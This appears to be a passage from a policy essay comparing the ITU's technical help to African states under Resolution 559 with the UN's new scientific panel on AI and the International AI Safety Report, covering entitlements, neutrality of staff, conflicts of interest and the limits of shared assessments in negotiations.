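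The resolution also instructed the Bureau to help any eligible country that asked. A government had to supply the coordinates of up to 20 points on its territory and the lowest angle at which its viewers' dishes could point at the satellite. The Bureau then looked for a suitable satellite position and channels, and could draw the smallest beam that covered all the points. It published its suggestions so that other applicants could avoid them, and governments whose requests clashed could withdraw them and file again.

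Regional bodies taught officials how to use this help. SADC held a hands-on workshop in Luanda in January 2020, and the African Telecommunications Union held one in Nairobi the next month. SADC repeated its training every year with experts from the Bureau. Pham Viet (2022), in *Implementation of Resolution 559 (WRC-19)*, listed two more workshops for that December, just before the next filing stage: one in Botswana for SADC's members and one online for all applicants.

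Forty-five of the 55 eligible countries applied. The Radio Regulations Board, an elected body that oversees how the Bureau applies the treaty, accepted late requests until July 2020 because of the pandemic. Mauritius, Seychelles and Madagascar could not find a good position in the newly opened stretches, so the Board let them use the ordinary procedure with the same protection. It also let an applicant place some of its points at sea, because no beam drawn only from points on land would have covered all its territory.

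The applicants still had to negotiate, because their new slots could disturb satellites that other governments operated or had planned. This produced 684 coordination cases. The Bureau proposed ways to settle them, such as entering a slot in the ITU's list with a note that the country must reach an agreement before using it. The Board also protected the new slots during the talks. If a competing satellite would have damaged a slot, the Bureau left its recorded margin unchanged, so later applicants had to protect the slot as if the damage had not happened. By mid-2023 the parties had settled about 87% of the individual frequency disputes, leaving 1,802 open.

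By then 41 of the 45 applicants had completed the procedure, and the other four lacked the resources to begin talks with the affected governments. The 2023 conference confirmed the 41 entries, according to ITU's *WRC-23 decisions included in the Minutes of Plenary meetings* (2024). In *ATU Celebration during WRC-23* (2023), the Bureau's director, Maniewicz, said the new slots had much better protection than the old ones.

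The Board called the Bureau's support "instrumental", but both belong to the ITU, and the 41 entries in a treaty are firmer evidence than a self-assessment. It is harder to tell how much the staff's help contributed to the success, because the same resolution also opened the orbit and gave the applicants priority. The four countries that stalled had the same priority and offer of help as the others, which suggests that a state still needs a few people of its own to write to its neighbours and agree terms.

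### What made the help possible

The Bureau could help 45 governments without taking sides because the 1977 plan had already entitled each country to a slot. Other governments had to adjust some of their own plans, and the Board reported that they had shown goodwill, but most of the slots the applicants received were in newly opened parts of the orbit.

Engineers could also solve the problem by calculation. Software calculates the margin at every point from the positions and power levels of all the satellites, and any government with the software can check the answer, so officials did not have to trust the Bureau the way they would have to trust a satellite operator's figures on lost customers.

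The Bureau gave similar help with FM radio. It supplied software and experts to 50 African governments, which worked together for 18 months to find room for more stations in a crowded 1984 frequency plan. The RCC, a telecoms organisation of former Soviet states, puts the number of new channels at 18,326 (RCC 2023).

Finally, the Bureau had a mandate from the conference, but that mandate had limits. A group of governments asked the Board to accept replies from a regional organisation when one of its members missed a deadline. The Board agreed to send the organisation copies of the reminders until the end of the 2023 conference. It refused to accept the organisation's replies because the treaty did not clearly allow an outside body to act for a government. Shared staff could therefore remind a ministry to reply but could not reply on its behalf.

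The Board also warned that other satellites could gradually damage the new slots unless conferences strengthened the rules that protect them. Only member states can change such rules, although a secretariat can repair their effects.

### Slots without satellites

There seems to be no published count of how many of the 41 slots are in use. According to ITU's *Space Plan Assignments Recorded in the Master Register*, a government ready to use a slot notifies the Bureau, which checks the details against the plan before entering them in the international register. In his 2023 speech, Maniewicz urged African governments to use the slots so that the achievement would have "a real impact on the African citizens".

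Lack of money is the likely obstacle. Space in Africa's *The Billion-Dollar Satellite Game* describes a cycle in which countries lose spectrum resources before they can find the funds and skills to use them. One solution is for countries to share a satellite. SatNews' *World Radiocommunication Conference revises the ITU Radio Regulations to support spectrum sharing* (2023) reported that the decision on the 41 countries was meant to make such regional systems possible.

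SADC's members were still planning their shared satellite in January 2026, when they met in Dar es Salaam. Maniewicz (2026), in *SADC Shared Satellite Forum 2026*, told them that a Bureau expert was there to help. The Citizen's *Dar es Salaam forum warns SADC of looming deadline* reported that the region would permanently lose its slot if it did not get the satellite into orbit within eight years. But TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026) says that the forum discussed eight slots that SADC had filed for under a different procedure, Resolution 170. The shared satellite might therefore not use any of the slots restored in 2023.

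A usable slot may have some value before launch, because a government can offer it to an operator or pool it with its neighbours. In the bargaining model, a slot could improve a country's outside option when the country buys satellite capacity. Using the slot to broadcast television still takes capital, which the ITU's engineers cannot supply.

### The UN scientific panel on AI

AI has no equivalent of the 1977 plan, which set out what each country was entitled to. The closest thing to a shared technical staff is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who come from all five UN regional groups. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

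The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report covers seven subjects, from the economy and security to child safety and governance. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to make good rules but may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

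Four months is very fast for a scientific assessment. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes six to seven years over each cycle, and its counterpart for biodiversity takes about three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article and previously negotiated on AI for the G77, explains that the long cycles leave time for extensive review of drafts. The AI panel will report every year and can publish shorter briefs in between, which receive less scientific scrutiny. A faster report is more useful in a field that changes monthly, but sceptical governments have more grounds to dismiss it.

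The climate and biodiversity panels also give governments a larger role. Governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists control the evidence. This makes it harder for governments to disown the findings later, but it also gives them more meetings to staff, and countries with few climate scientists or AI researchers would find it hardest to use those meetings well. The intergovernmental body that the G77 wanted for AI could have given its members more formal control, but the largest members would probably have held most of that control.

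The preliminary report came out on a Wednesday and the Global Dialogue in Geneva opened the following Monday, so delegates had two full working days to read it. The panel's website offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French. A delegate who works in Spanish or Arabic has to rely on the summary, a translation program or a colleague.

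### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is an older assessment, also chaired by Bengio. It came out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where governments backed a shared scientific report on the most capable AI systems. Independent experts write it, and an advisory panel comments on drafts. Around 30 countries nominate members of the panel, as do the UN, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with more than 100 experts contributing.

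The International AI Safety Report has a narrower subject than the UN panel's report. It reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can manage them, and it deliberately makes no policy recommendations. Some developing countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, nominated advisers, but about 160 UN members did not. Any government can still download the report, and one without an AI institute can learn from it in a few days what its staff would otherwise need months to collect.

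### Whether the assessments reached a negotiated text

An assessment affects a negotiation if it leads a delegation to change its demands or accept wording it would otherwise have refused. The UN panel has had little opportunity to do this, because delegations did not negotiate a text at the Geneva dialogue.

A better test will come in New York in May 2027, when the panel presents its next annual report and governments look for common understandings. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact that September. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the dialogue's new co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, use the panel's work as a guide when choosing themes and running the consultations. This could matter a good deal for Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about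 50,000 people and few AI specialists.

The International AI Safety Report has had more opportunities to influence negotiations. Its first full edition came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit of February 2025, but the summit's statement was mainly about inclusion and sustainable development. Britain, which had provided the report's secretariat, refused to sign the statement. This suggests that a shared account of the risks did not determine what governments wanted to discuss. The report may still have influenced individual delegations, which rarely record why they accepted a phrase.

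Radio is different because the staff's calculations went almost directly into the law. When the Bureau found a good position and channels for a country and the other governments agreed, these became that country's entry in the treaty. Negotiators have no similar way to turn the finding that safeguards are falling behind into a clause.

### What an assessment leaves to governments

Two governments can accept the same scientific finding and still want opposite things. Suppose a proposed clause would delay the most powerful models for six months of testing, and a panel estimates a 10% chance that the delay would prevent a disaster that would do 50 points of harm to each country. Each country's expected benefit is 0.1 × 50 = 5. The first country already has advanced AI and loses only 3 from the delay, so it gains 2 overall. The second is still waiting for access and loses 8, so it ends up 3 worse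 off and rejects the clause.

If better evidence raised the estimate to 20%, the expected benefit would be 10 and both countries would gain, so the assessment alone could produce an agreement. If the estimate were 12%, the first country would gain 3 and the second would lose 2. They could still agree if the first gave the second something worth between 2 and 3, such as access to its models. Scientists can supply the percentage, but the second country's negotiator has to notice that the first could offer this much and still gain, and ask for the right amount.

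Panel members cannot do this for their governments because they have to treat every country alike. The panel also has only 40 members, so at least 153 of the UN's 193 member states have no national on it. Its reports must be "non-prescriptive", so they won't recommend which of two bracketed phrases a delegate should choose.

The panel also can do little about the gap between governments and frontier companies, because it summarises existing research, much of which the industry funds, and has no power to demand unpublished test results.

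| | Resolution 559 | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| What each state could claim | A broadcasting slot under the 1977 plan | Nothing specific |
| The problem | Find a position with tolerable interference | Assess the opportunities and risks of AI |
| What the secretariat could do | Calculate positions and advise each government | Mostly administrative support for the experts |
| The result | 41 new entries in a treaty | Annual reports and shorter briefs |

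AI negotiators could give a secretariat more to do by writing entitlements that staff can calculate and check. If a text promised each of 40 poor countries 100,000 hours a year on an advanced chip, the total would be 4 million hours, or about 460 chips running all year. Staff could publish a list of the countries that had received their share and help the rest to apply. So far the texts on AI capacity have mostly offered encouragement and invitations, which give staff nothing to measure. The countries that own the chips would have to agree to supply them, and the need for such agreement also stalled the funds for cyber security and AI.

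### Who pays for neutral staff

Governments did not trust UN staff to advise the AI panel as ITU staff had advised satellite applicants. Oweke writes that they wanted to limit the UN to administrative and logistical support. He says UN bodies responsible for AI compete for a shrinking pool of donations. Some lobby governments to take positions that would strengthen their mandates, or interpret the rules in ways that suit them. A small delegation that asks such a body for neutral advice could therefore get advice that favours giving the body more work. This is a milder version of the satellite operator's conflict of interest, and it fits Tallberg's expectation that officials bring their own preferences to the text.

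The clearest example is the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which took over from the Secretary-General's technology envoy in 2025. Other agencies had resisted the envoy's plans for a central UN role. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes the office as the secretariat for both the panel and the dialogue. Oweke says that governments were unwilling to give it that job and preferred to draw on a working group of several UN agencies. Either way, the resolution provided no new money for staff.

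According to Chatham House, the office would apparently depend on voluntary contributions, including from technology companies. The UN has to disclose such contributions, but disclosure does not remove a donor's influence. If a company paid for several of the staff who organise a dialogue, those staff might hesitate to schedule a session on the company's failures, even if nobody asked them to avoid it. Companies also fund the ITU through membership fees, but the Bureau's calculations for Resolution 559 were easy to check and left little room for favouritism.

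The panel's independence from industry is also in dispute. Oweke counts four of the 40 experts whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. In September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*). These links do not prove that anyone changed a finding, and it would be odd for AI companies to seek a warning that safeguards are inadequate. But a conflict of interest can also affect which subjects experts leave out, which is hard for readers to detect.

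Clear rules on conflicts of interest would help the AI panel. The climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of governments that sets the panel's rules, including these. Oweke notes that the AI resolution did not say how the AI panel's rules should be made, because governments could not agree on more detailed principles. But excluding everyone with industry ties would shut out company researchers, who are among the few people who have worked on the most advanced models.

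### The case for shared assessments

Supporters of the panel mostly accept that it cannot negotiate for anyone, but they value it because it gives every delegation the same starting facts. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand" and stressed that the report was available to every government. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported Bengio's argument that policymakers have to understand AI systems to act effectively, at a time when capabilities are outpacing both science and governments' ability to adapt.

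The panel is especially useful to the countries with the fewest experts. Britain already has an institute that tests AI models, so it learns less from the panel than Malawi does. The panel's free assessment also helps counter biased advice, because officials can compare a company's claim with the conclusions of 40 experts from many countries. They need to know the subject well enough to find the relevant passage, but that takes far less expertise than doing the research.

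Chatham House calls the new UN bodies mostly powerless but thinks they could still establish norms, and it prefers imperfect cooperation to none. The AI panel is also young, and a new scientific body can influence a treaty. Governments drew on the climate panel's first report, published in 1990, when they negotiated the UN climate convention of 1992.

Some improvements would cost little. If the panel published its 2027 report in early March, delegations would have two months to read it before the New York dialogue instead of two working days. A full translation into all six UN languages would let more ministries read beyond the summary. The panel could also devote one of its shorter briefs to a disputed subject in the consultations, such as how reliable current safety tests are, and publish it in time for diplomats without an engineer to consult to read it before the meeting.
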